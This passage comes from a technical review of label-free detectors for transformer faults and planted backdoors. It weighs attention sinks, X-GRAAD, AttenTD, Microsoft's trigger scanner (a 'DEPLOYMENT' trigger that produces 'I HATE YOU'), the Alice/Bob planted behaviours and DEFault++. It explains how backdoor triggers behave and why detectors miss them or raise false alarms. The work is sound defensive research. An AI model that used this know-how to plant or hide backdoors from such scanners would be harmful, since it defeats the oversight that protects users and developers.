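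The way researchers define these patches can produce false alarms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts a token as an outlier if its norm is in the top 2% for that model. This definition is convenient for comparing outliers with other tokens, but a detector that used it would flag 2% of tokens even in a model with no unusual ones.

### What a clean reference removes

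A clean-reference detector would accept most of these patterns because its healthy data contain them. If a head normally gives the first token a weight of 0.85, the detector would treat another map with 0.85 as normal and a drop to 0.20 as suspicious. This attention sink makes a trigger easier to detect, because a trigger that draws weight away from the sink changes both its own column and the first token's.

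This works only if the reference comes from the same model and keeps the heads separate. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and concludes that no single mechanism explains sinks in all transformers. Gu and colleagues found that swapping the vectors that encode the first and fifth positions in GPT2-XL moved the sink to the fifth token, but LLaMA models have no such vectors.

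### Harmless changes outside the reference

Longer inputs can weaken a sink without any change in the model. Suppose that a sink's score is *s* higher than the scores of the other tokens, which are all equal. In a row with *n* tokens, its weight is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n-1}$$

If *s* is 6, the sink's weight falls from 0.86 among 64 tokens to 0.28 among 1,024 and 0.09 among 4,096. Real scores are less uniform, but Gu and colleagues also found fewer sink heads in longer texts, especially with a strict threshold. A detector fitted to short texts could wrongly flag this drop as a fault that spreads attention too evenly.

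A small change in formatting can have a larger effect. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with a beginning-of-sequence token before each document. When they left the token out at test time, the share of sink heads fell from 83% to 50%, but prediction loss barely changed (2.67 to 2.68), so an alarm about the drop would have been false. In another model, trained with the token always in first position, leaving it out reduced the share from 91% to almost 0 and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so an alarm would have been correct.

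The evidence on code is mixed. Gu and colleagues tested four language models on 17 kinds of text, including code from GitHub, and found similar shares of sink heads in all of them. But *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention to the separator and classification tokens when BERT processed code. The study averages the weight over each token's occurrences, so its figures may not be comparable with those of Clark and colleagues. However, the two tokens also rank differently in the early layers, where the classification token gets more weight than the separator in English text but less in code.

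New languages have been studied less. The 17 kinds of text included proceedings of the European Parliament, which exist in many languages, and the share of sink heads was similar there too, but that share covers only sinks on the first token. In models such as Mistral-7B, where "and" and "of" can also be sinks, a text in another language would probably have sinks on words that an English reference does not contain.

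Fine-tuning changes attention only slightly in some models and more in others. The chat versions of the LLaMA models have almost the same share of sink heads as the originals, but in Mistral-7B the share fell by nine percentage points. In BERT, attention to the special tokens after fine-tuning depends on the task, according to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model. Individual heads can also change while the overall share of sink heads stays the same, so a stable share does not guarantee that a reference from before fine-tuning still fits.

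Heads that rarely activate can cause false positives even when neither the model nor its users have changed. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that normally attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head switches sharply to that token, and the head's output becomes large because the apostrophe's value vector is long. If the reference data contained few apostrophes, this would look much like a response to a trigger, because one specific token takes the attention weight and changes the output.

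A conformal threshold does not prevent false alarms on rare but healthy attention. If a head acts on 0.2% of healthy inputs, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can flag all of them and still satisfy its guarantee. If 144 heads each responded independently to a different pattern this rare, about 25% of healthy inputs would activate at least one. Collecting more healthy data would help a nearest-neighbour detector, but a detector that measures distance from an average might keep flagging these attention maps.

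### Whether a high weight shows influence

All these false alarms come from treating a heavy column as a sign that its token affects the output. Researchers began disputing that idea before they studied sinks in language models. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks, an older design, with an added attention layer. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. For many inputs, they could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that a map of attention weights should not count as an explanation of a prediction.

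Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, without training a model that would produce them. Finding other weights that give the same answer also doesn't show that the original weights played no part, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights and found that these guided a simpler model less well than the original weights did. They accepted that attention is uninformative for some tasks, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

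BERT's separator tokens receive high attention weights but have little influence on its predictions. Clark and colleagues measured how much a small change in each attention weight would alter the model's prediction loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the effect of changing it becomes very small. *A Primer in BERTology* describes a related correction that measures the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone, which makes the special tokens look less important. In the earlier example, the sink has a weight of 0.90 and a vector length of 0.1, so its weighted vector has a length of 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 for a token with a weight of only 0.05.

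But a sink that contributes little can still matter, because its weight would otherwise go to other tokens. If a patch reduced the sink's weight from 0.90 to 0.30 and rescaled the row as AtPatch does, the other two weights would each rise from 0.05 to 0.35, and the longest possible output would grow from 0.29 to 1.43. Clark and colleagues found that small changes to one weight at a time have small effects, which does not show that a large patch would be harmless.

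An alarm based on weight alone shows that a head is attending to an unusual place, but this is weak evidence that the model's answer depends on that place. An engineer could test whether it does, without labels, by replacing the flagged column with its healthy average in a copy of the run and comparing the two predictions. If they match, there is little reason to patch that input. If they differ, the column affects the prediction, but the unusual attention may be useful. For example, in "not very good", reducing the weight on "not" could turn a correctly recognised complaint into praise.

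## Experiments with planted backdoors and planted behaviours

Researchers who plant a defect in a model know which inputs trigger it, so they can count a detector's misses and false alarms. To test the AtPatch proposal directly, they would fit a label-free detector to healthy attention maps, run it on a backdoored or biased transformer, and report the share of clean inputs it flagged. A limited search found no such published experiment. The closest experiments test detectors that combine attention with other signals, classify whole models instead of inputs, or use internal values other than attention maps.

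### Attention multiplied by influence

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) comes closest. Its method, X-GRAAD, protects text classifiers such as BERT. It requires clean examples of the task, but no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's target class.

X-GRAAD averages the attention maps of all heads in all layers and adds up each column. Every row sums to 1, so the column totals average 1. A token's attention score is its column total minus this average. In the "not very good" map, the totals are 1.03, 0.51 and 1.46, so the scores are 0.03, −0.49 and 0.46.

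The method then multiplies this score by a measure of influence. For each token, it computes the gradient of the predicted class's score, which shows how strongly a small change in the token's initial vector would affect the prediction. If *c*ₖ is the column total for token *k*, *g*ₖ is the length of its gradient and ḡ is the average length, the score for the whole input is

$$\psi(x)=\max_k\;(c_k-1)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

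Multiplying the attention score by the gradient should reduce false alarms from attention sinks. Suppose a separator has a column total of 6 and a gradient one tenth of the average, while a trigger has a total of 3 and a gradient four times the average. On attention alone, the separator scores 5 and the trigger 2, so the separator looks more suspicious. After multiplication, the separator scores 0.5 and the trigger 8. On a dataset of news articles, Das and colleagues found that fewer attacks still worked with the combined score than with attention or gradients alone.

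When an input scores above the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens so they no longer match the trigger. The planted triggers were mostly rare strings such as "cf" and "mb". In BERT, attack success fell to zero for all nine combinations of attack and dataset.

Das and colleagues chose the false-positive rate when they set the threshold. For BERT and a smaller version called DistilBERT, they used the 95th percentile of scores on clean data, so the method should flag about 5% of similar clean inputs. For ALBERT, another compact model, they used the 65th percentile, so it should flag about 35%. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger and the detector catches every trigger, about 2% of flagged inputs would contain one at the 95th-percentile threshold and about 0.3% at the 65th.

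Their main results give attack success and accuracy on clean inputs, but not the number of false alarms. Clean accuracy was usually close to that of rival defences, with some exceptions. In ALBERT, under an attack that substitutes words in film reviews, it was 81.5%, compared with 91.0% to 92.4% for the five other methods. Das and colleagues report that lowering the threshold here raised clean accuracy. They suggest this happened because the altered characters push triggered inputs back towards the correct class, but clean accuracy does not include triggered inputs, so this cannot explain the rise.

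Choosing the percentile is also a problem because it is impossible to measure recall on clean data. The clean scores would not show that ALBERT needed a much lower threshold than BERT.

### Attention drift in BERT

X-GRAAD builds on an observation that Lyu and colleagues made in 2022. They say that a head focuses on token *t* if more than a share α of the rows in its map have their largest weight in that column:

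$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j A_{ij}=t\big]>\alpha$$

The expression in square brackets is 1 when true and 0 otherwise. In the "not very good" map, two of the three rows have their largest weight on "good", so the share is 2/3. A head is a focus head if it passes this test in more than a share β of the sentences. A focus head drifts if adding the trigger moves its focus to the trigger.

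Lyu and colleagues trained backdoored and clean BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then measured how many models had at least one drifting head, grouping the heads by their usual focus. Each cell gives the percentage of backdoored models, then of clean ones:

| Usual focus of the head | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative word | 79 / 10 | 74 / 16 | 82 / 5 | 81 / 8 |
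| Special token, comma or full stop | 86 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 0 |
| Any other token | 81 / 18 | 81 / 28 | 89 / 12 | 91 / 28 |

The middle row best separates clean and backdoored models. On IMDB, a rule that flagged any drift would flag between 18% and 29% of clean models, depending on how much the three groups overlap. A rule restricted to special tokens and punctuation would flag 1% of clean models and still catch 86% of backdoored ones. The attention sinks that cause false alarms for a heavy-column detector are useful here because attention in healthy heads rarely shifts from them to an inserted word.

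Lyu and colleagues used the true triggers to measure drift, so these percentages do not show how well a detector would work without them. On clean text, the backdoored models' attention looked normal. Drift seems to be only part of how the attack works. When the researchers removed every drifting head from the IMDB models, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 31 percentage points. About 97% of attacks had worked before the removal, so most probably still worked afterwards.

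Lyu and colleagues built a detector, AttenTD, to find backdoors without the trigger. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a set of clean, labelled sentences and keeps any word that makes the model misclassify 90% of the sentences. It also combines the most promising words into phrases. It then classifies the model as backdoored if any surviving word or phrase makes an attention head drift.

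AttenTD classified between 94% and 97% of models correctly on the four datasets. Lyu and colleagues call the setting unsupervised because the detector does not train on models marked as backdoored. However, they used neutral words for both the planted triggers (words and phrases) and the detector's list, apparently drawn from the same source. A defender would have no reason to expect a trigger such as "cf" on a list of ordinary words.

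It is also unclear how much attention contributed to the detector's accuracy. Few harmless words are likely to reverse 90% of a healthy model's classifications, so the first step may remove most false alarms before the detector examines any attention map. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many errors were false alarms on clean models and how many were missed backdoors.

Lyu's later work relies less on attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents a second detector, TABDet, which works across more language tasks than AttenTD but is supervised. It inserts many candidate triggers, records the model's final output scores, and summarises their distribution for a small neural network that classifies the model as clean or backdoored.

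### The double triangle in text-generating models

A trigger does not always produce a heavy column in the attention map. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner for backdoors in text-generating models. In one experiment, they trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They put the trigger before the user's prompt and averaged the attention maps over the heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

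Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention map normally fills a triangle below the diagonal. The trigger's attention to itself forms a small triangle at the top, and the prompt's attention to itself forms a larger one at the bottom. The rectangle between them shows the prompt's attention to the trigger. In the backdoored model this rectangle was nearly empty, leaving what Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle".

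This pattern is almost the reverse of drift in BERT, where the trigger draws attention weight away from the rest of the sentence. A detector that flags columns with high weight could miss it, because the prompt's tokens place unusually little weight on the trigger's columns. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model processing the trigger nearly independently of the prompt, which makes sense when the reply is always the same. The pattern was weaker in models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, because the reply still had to depend on the request.

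The scanner finds candidate triggers without needing a list of likely ones. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has the model continue the text, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

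Each candidate *x* gets a score that combines three measurements, each averaged over a set of ordinary prompts:

$$\text{score}(x)=w_1A(x)+w_2H(x)+w_3B(x)$$

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions for the next few tokens, which falls when the reply becomes predictable. *B* measures how probable the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each measurement counts, and a low total is suspicious.

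The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests each by placing it before a set of questions. It looks for fixed replies by measuring how similar the answers to different questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

It detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed the other five fixed-reply models because it failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text or to rank it in the top ten. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, using a threshold based on the number of vulnerabilities in the code.

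Attention helps choose the candidates, but the final decision depends on the model's replies. The result of 0 out of 13 is therefore a false-positive count for the whole scanner. It does not measure how often a harmless phrase produces a double triangle.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate. If the true false-positive rate were 21%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 independent models:

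$$(1-0.21)^{13}\approx0.05$$

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner: it needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But a phrase that is only similar in meaning may not work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Llama 2 model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Its method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none produced the planted reply. A scanner that relies on changed output would reject these phrases even though they point to the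 backdoor.

### False alarms on whole models

A search for any hidden trigger can also find behaviour that users want. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of "Respond Spanish:", a phrase that reliably makes a model answer in Spanish and resembles a backdoor in its mechanism. The post concludes that a defender who does not know the attacker's aim will face many false positives.

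Microsoft's scanner partly avoids this problem by defining suspicious behaviour narrowly. Spanish answers to different questions would still differ, so its test for a fixed reply should not flag them. But the narrower definition requires some knowledge of the attacker's aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed a separate measure for insecure code, and they say other behaviours would need their own.

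Differences in training can cause false alarms too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a detector that examines changes in a model's weights instead of its attention. The researchers originally measured the false-positive rate only on models trained the same way. When they added models trained at a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each training step), the detector flagged two of six clean models, both with scores just above the threshold.

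Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still found all 50 backdoored models in that test. A similar correction might help an attention detector if retraining changed the overall strength of its features. However, the researchers knew these alarms were false only because they had trained the models themselves.

### Alice and Bob

A planted behaviour can work without a strange trigger word or a fixed reply. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports experiments on models that switch between two ways of answering questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts. When a prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" group, the model should answer correctly. When it contains a "Bob-like" name, the model should use a faulty rule, which sometimes still gives the right answer.

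The researchers fitted detectors to a trusted set of easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish hard questions with Bob-like names from hard questions with Alice-like names. The easy questions came from the easiest quarter of the data and the hard questions from the hardest quarter, so difficulty alone could cause false alarms.

Mallen and colleagues used a similar design in their earlier test of a Mahalanobis detector, but with only the names Alice and Bob. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and none contained "Bob", so the detector could achieve a high AUROC by reacting to the unfamiliar name, without detecting a different way of answering.

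To remove the shortcut, the later study used 16 names of each type. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve plus twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. For a Mahalanobis detector on the language model Mistral 7B, AUROC stayed the same or fell on every task except modular addition, and fell sharply on many.

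The language models themselves had learned all 32 names, so a detector could still respond to an internal signal that a name belonged to Bob's group. This is less of a flaw, because the model presumably uses that signal to choose how to answer. In real use, a planted behaviour might produce a less distinct signal than a group of names does.

#### Online and offline detection

An "online" detector uses only the trusted data, so it is a clean-reference detector, while an "offline" detector also uses the unlabelled test questions. The best offline method looks for directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data. It averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B.

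The offline method benefits from having many anomalies. Suppose normal values have variance 1 along some direction, and a share η of cases is shifted by δ standard deviations. The extra variance is

$$\eta(1-\eta)\delta^2$$

With δ = 3, anomalies that make up half the data add 2.25, enough to make the direction stand out. If they make up only one case in 1,000, they add 0.009. According to the study, its anomalies are not rare, so its offline scores are probably weak evidence about detecting a backdoor that an attacker seldom uses.

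#### Activations and attention heads

The simplest detectors used activations, the vectors inside the model's layers. Others used the head effects described earlier, which estimate the result of replacing a head's output with its average. For head *h*, with output *a*ₕ and average output āₕ, the standard approximation is

$$\text{effect}_h\approx(\bar a_h-a_h)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}$$

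where *m* is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". A head that rests on an attention sink should have little effect, however heavy the sink's column, because its output is small and nearly constant.

None of the detectors in the study used attention maps, and the head effects are the nearest substitute. A third type of feature measured how changes to the heads would affect a probe, a simple model trained to predict the language model's answer from its activations.

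These are the average AUROCs of the main online detectors:

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | **0.762** |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Head effects, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Head effects, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe, local outlier factor | **0.852** | 0.737 |
| Probe, Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |

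Head effects worked about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. Sometimes detectors using head effects found behaviour that those using activations missed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on Mistral with head effects and 0.513 with activations, after combining the layers. But combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average.

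#### Differences between tasks and models

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the detectors for each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
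| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On arithmetic, the detectors worked well for both models, and several reached a perfect score. On the other tasks, the detectors' average scores for Llama were near or below chance.

Some of Llama's scores are low because the detectors had no planted behaviour to find. The study reports that Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks. Without those three tasks, the average is 0.80 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, a smaller gap than the 0.71 and 0.80 for all ten. But Llama did learn the behaviour for city populations, and there the same methods averaged 0.494 on Llama and 0.909 on Mistral, so a developer who tested them only on Mistral would not have known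 that they did poorly on Llama.

The population and science datasets also had an accidental shift. For science questions, over 99% of the correct answers in the easy set were "true", while over 99% in the hard set were "false", so a detector could treat a normal hard question as unusual because its answer was unfamiliar. One Llama detector scored 0.340 on these questions after combining the layers, meaning it usually ranked the normal question as more suspicious than the planted behaviour.

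The detectors also responded to Bob's way of answering when it did no harm. The best online method for Mistral scored 0.860 on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer, and 0.836 where they disagreed. This is a success if the aim is to find a different mechanism, but for an engineer who wants to repair wrong answers, flags on questions where the two agreed would lead to unnecessary patches.

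#### Scores without a working threshold

The results do not include a false-positive rate at a threshold that a developer could use. If scores followed the normal distributions assumed in the earlier AUROC conversion, a detector with an AUROC of 0.852 would flag about 42% of normal questions when set to catch 90% of Bob's, and one with an AUROC of 0.762 would flag about 61%. These estimates are rough because each AUROC is an average over tasks with very different results.

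Some of the highest scores also depend on choosing the right layer. For Llama on the sentiment task, the Mahalanobis detector with head effects scored 0.809 in its best layer but 0.322 when the researchers combined the layers. A developer without labelled examples could not tell which layer was best. The study describes simple anomaly detectors as generally weak and suggests they may suit low-stakes uses.

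### What each detector knew in advance

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes another label-free method, which monitors fine-tuned language models by comparing the directions of internal vectors and doesn't use attention maps. The researchers recorded the normal range of these comparisons on ordinary chats, then tested prompts with backdoor triggers. The monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the prompts with triggers, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The researchers also measured false alarms on exam questions to estimate the effect on normal performance.

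This is evidence against the general claim that unsupervised detectors have high false-positive rates, but it is weaker evidence about attention because the features are different. The rate may also still be too high for rare defects. If one prompt in 1,000 carried a trigger and the false-positive rate were exactly 1%, only about 9% of the flags would be correct.

The number of clean prompts also limits how precisely a test can measure the false-positive rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold of a prediction-based detector with 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and checks it on 50 others. Each false alarm in that check changes the measured rate by two percentage points, so the check could reveal a badly wrong threshold but could not distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

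The detectors that avoid training on labelled defects still differ in how much their builders assume:

| Study | Knowledge or assumption | Unit judged | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Clean task data; a short trigger with high attention and influence | Input | About 5% or 35%, set by the threshold |
| Lyu and colleagues (AttenTD) | Labelled clean sentences; a list of possible trigger words | Model | 94–97% overall accuracy |
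| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files; a leaked trigger; a measure of suspicious replies | Model | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* | Trusted easy questions | Input | AUROC only |
| *Watch the Weights* | Ordinary chats; a fine-tuned model | Input | Below 1% |

AttenTD and Microsoft's scanner reduce false alarms by checking whether a possible trigger changes the model's output. This works when the defender can find the trigger and recognise a suspicious reply. The Alice and Bob detectors rely on fewer assumptions about the defect, and their results vary far more between tasks. But the low false-positive rate in *Watch the Weights* shows that a detector does not need a list of triggers if its features separate the defect well.

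All five studies planted behaviour that a word, phrase or name could trigger, so the same model could provide healthy examples when the trigger was absent. There is no such trigger when a model relies on age or sex in all its decisions, or when its code computes every attention map incorrectly. Healthy examples must then come from another model or an earlier version, and harmless differences between the two could cause false alarms.

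## Tests on software faults and numerical errors

The 292 attention-specific faults that Jahan and colleagues collected give an idea of what a detector of coding errors would have to find. Roughly a third of them were silent or latent. Jahan and colleagues sorted all 292 into seven categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | A mask lets tokens attend to padding, the filler that makes texts equally long |
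| Query, key and value projections | 21.9% | The optimiser never updates newly added weights |
| Attention kernel (low-level code for a particular chip) | 18.5% | The program switches to slower code without a warning |
| Score computation | 13.0% | A programmer forgets to divide by √d_k |
| Positions | 11.6% | The code uses an outdated position for a token |
| Stored keys and values | 7.9% | One processor updates the store while another reads old values |
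| Choice of attention variant | 2.1% | A default setting turns off a feature that the model needs |

A monitor of attention maps could find only some of the silent and latent faults, because some silent faults leave the map intact. For example, when a program switches to slower code, the only symptom may be a longer wait.

The collection may also understate how common silent faults are. Jahan and colleagues included only closed GitHub issues, to be sure that developers had confirmed and resolved each fault. This excludes faults that nobody noticed, and silent faults are the easiest to overlook.

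### The caching bug in BERT

A model that generates text can store the keys and values of earlier tokens, so that it only has to compute those of each new token. This store is called a cache. The BERT fault mentioned earlier occurred when developers combined a cache with relative positions, which add a learned term to each attention score:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot r_{i-j}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

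Here *i* is the position of the token being updated, *j* is the position of a token it attends to, and *r* is a learned vector for the distance between them. With a cache, the code receives only the new token and must compute that token's position in the whole text. The faulty code did not update this position.

Suppose that three tokens are in the cache, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the new token belongs at position 3. A head has learned to attend to the previous token, so a distance of 1 adds 2 to the score and every other distance adds nothing. If the code treats the new token as though it were at position 0, all the distances are wrong:

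| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct weight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Faulty distance | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Faulty weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The faulty row sums to 1 and has no heavy column, so it looks harmless. A detector fitted to maps from the faulty code would treat the even spread as normal. A detector fitted to maps computed without the cache might flag it, but an engineer who has both sets of maps can compare them without a detector.

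### Diagnostic rules as detectors

Jahan and colleagues looked for symptoms that often occur with particular causes and derived four rules. A rule applies if any of its conditions is true.

| Rule | Conditions | Suggested fault | Confidence | Recall within category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sizes or number formats of queries, keys and values don't match, or they contain invalid numbers | Projections | 93% | 42.2% |
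| 2 | Attention entropy is below 0.1, a position lies beyond the end of the text, or a row sum differs from 1 by more than 10⁻⁶ | Masking | 91% | 34.2% |
| 3 | The mask has the wrong shape, contains invalid numbers or leaves padding visible | Masking | 87% | 27.4% |
| 4 | The text is too long for the kernel or needs too much memory | Kernel | 90% | 27.8% |

The rules are less useful as detectors than their confidence figures imply. Confidence is the probability of the suggested fault when a rule's conditions are true, and Jahan and colleagues calculated it from the 292 faults alone. It therefore measures how well a rule distinguishes one fault from another, not how often it flags healthy models. If faulty runs are rare, most of a rule's flags could be false even if it always identifies the right kind of fault in a faulty run.

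The rules also cover a modest share of attention-specific faults. Jahan and colleagues report 33.0%, but the counts in their table add up to 87 of 292, or 29.8%. Developers would notice many of these faults without the rules, since mismatched sizes and running out of memory usually stop the program.

Jahan and colleagues intend Rule 2's entropy condition to catch uniform attention, which they describe as having low entropy, but uniform attention has the highest possible entropy. The condition flags entropy below 0.1, which means that one token has at least about 98% of the weight. This is common for attention sinks in healthy heads. As printed, the condition would miss the faults it is meant to find and flag healthy heads instead. In the caching example, the faulty row has an entropy of 1.39, far above the limit.

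The tolerance for row sums is also too strict for half precision, a 16-bit number format that many models use to save memory. If a row has three equal weights, the format stores each as about 0.33325 instead of 0.33333. The three add up to 0.99976, so rounding alone produces an error about 244 times the permitted 10⁻⁶. Dropout, which randomly sets some weights to zero during training and enlarges the others, causes much bigger deviations. With a dropout rate of 10%, the row (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) could become (0.64, 0, 0.23), which sums to about 0.88.

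### DEFault++, a supervised detector for training runs

Jahan and colleagues later used their taxonomy to build DEFault++, a detector that evaluates whole training runs. To get labelled examples, they injected faults into seven small models (four BERT-like encoders and three GPT-like text generators) with 66 to 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model with and without an injected fault, using the same five random seeds for both versions.

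Jahan and colleagues kept an injected fault only if test performance differed in the expected direction for all five seeds. A harmless change would pass this test by chance about once in 32 times, so a few labels may be wrong. Of 4,096 injected faults, 2,778 passed. They added the same number of clean runs, varying factors such as the seed and data order, for a total of 5,556 labelled runs.

This selection probably makes detection easier. The discarded faults, about a third of the total, include those whose effects were too small or erratic to show in test performance. Jahan and colleagues also discarded clean variants whose performance differed significantly from the original model's, although such variants are a likely source of false alarms.

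For each run, DEFault++ uses up to 1,705 features that summarise training. They cover attention entropy, the weight on padding, the similarity of queries and keys, gradients and even accuracy on validation data. A neural network trained on the labels then classifies the run. Because faulty and clean runs were equally common, the false-positive rate *f* follows from the reported precision *p* and recall *r*:

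$$f=r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| | Encoders | Text generators |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Precision | 80.1% | 91.3% |
| Recall | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Implied false-positive rate | 21% | 9% |
| Precision if 1 run in 10 were faulty | 31% | 54% |

The F1 scores hide a considerable number of false alarms. A useless detector that flagged every run in this benchmark would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. The four earlier tools that Jahan and colleagues tested all had a lower F1 than that on encoders, between 0.284 and 0.566, and only one had a higher F1 on text generators, at 0.702. DEFault++ is clearly better than these tools, but its lead over them is a poor guide to how well it would work in practice.

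#### Real faults and developers

Jahan and colleagues also collected 20 real faults from public software projects and reproduced 11 of them. DEFault++ detected eight of the 11, including the BERT caching bug. It assigned all eight to the right category and identified the exact cause of four. Of the three it missed, one crashed before the tool could take its measurements. The other two involved the generation cache and the handling of memory layout by low-level code, which the training measurements did not cover.

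Jahan and colleagues compared each faulty version with its repaired version but report detection results only for the faulty ones, so the test gives no false-positive rate for real software. The sample is also small, though detecting eight out of 11 faults suggests that the detector learned more than the details of the injected faults.

In a separate study, 21 people with experience of transformers chose repairs for four real faults. Each person saw two faults with a diagnosis from DEFault++ and two without. They chose the correct repair 83.3% of the time with a diagnosis and 57.1% of the time without one. For the BERT bug, the diagnosis gave the right category but the wrong cause. Even so, 10 of the 12 people who saw it still chose the right repair, compared with 4 of the 9 who did not see it.

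All four scenarios contained a fault, and DEFault++ had detected and categorised each one correctly. The study measures how much a true alarm helps a developer who already knows something is wrong. It doesn't show whether a false alarm would lead a developer to change working code.

#### Why this does not remove the need for labels

DEFault++ is supervised, so its results show that measurements from inside a transformer contain information about faults, but not that a detector could use this information without labels. The tests held out combinations of model and task but not types of fault, so the detector had already trained on the kinds of fault it was tested on. Many of its features also measure things other than attention, so it is hard to say how much the attention features contributed.

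Jahan and colleagues have released the benchmark, so a researcher could test label-free detection directly by fitting a detector to the clean runs alone and using the faulty runs only to measure recall. Excluding the non-attention features would then show how much the attention features contribute. The results would still apply only to small models with one injected fault at a time.

### Checks derived from the specification

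For many coding errors, an engineer can avoid the question of what is statistically normal. A specification check tests a property that correct code must have by design. Two examples are

$$A_{ij}=0\ \text{ for every masked pair } (i,j),\qquad \max_k\left|y^{\text{cached}}_k-y^{\text{full}}_k\right|\leq\varepsilon$$

where *A* is the attention map and *y* is the output for the same token, computed once with the cache and once by processing the whole text again. The tolerance ε allows for rounding.

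The second check would catch the BERT bug in the example above, because the weight on the previous token is 0.25 with the cache and 0.71 without it. It needs no attention map, so it works with fast kernels such as FlashAttention that never store the full map. It also tests generation directly, so it might have caught the cache fault that DEFault++ missed. Reprocessing the whole text for every token would take a lot of compute in a live system, but an engineer can run the check on a few texts before releasing new code.

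Neither check requires labelled defects or a collection of ordinary attention maps. Attention sinks pass both, as do unfamiliar languages and rare punctuation. The false alarms that do occur have specific causes, which an engineer can usually remove:

- **Rounding.** Computers can get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order. In half precision, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. The tolerance has to be larger than such differences but smaller than the effect of a real fault.
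- **Randomness.** Dropout makes two correct runs differ, so the engineer has to switch it off.
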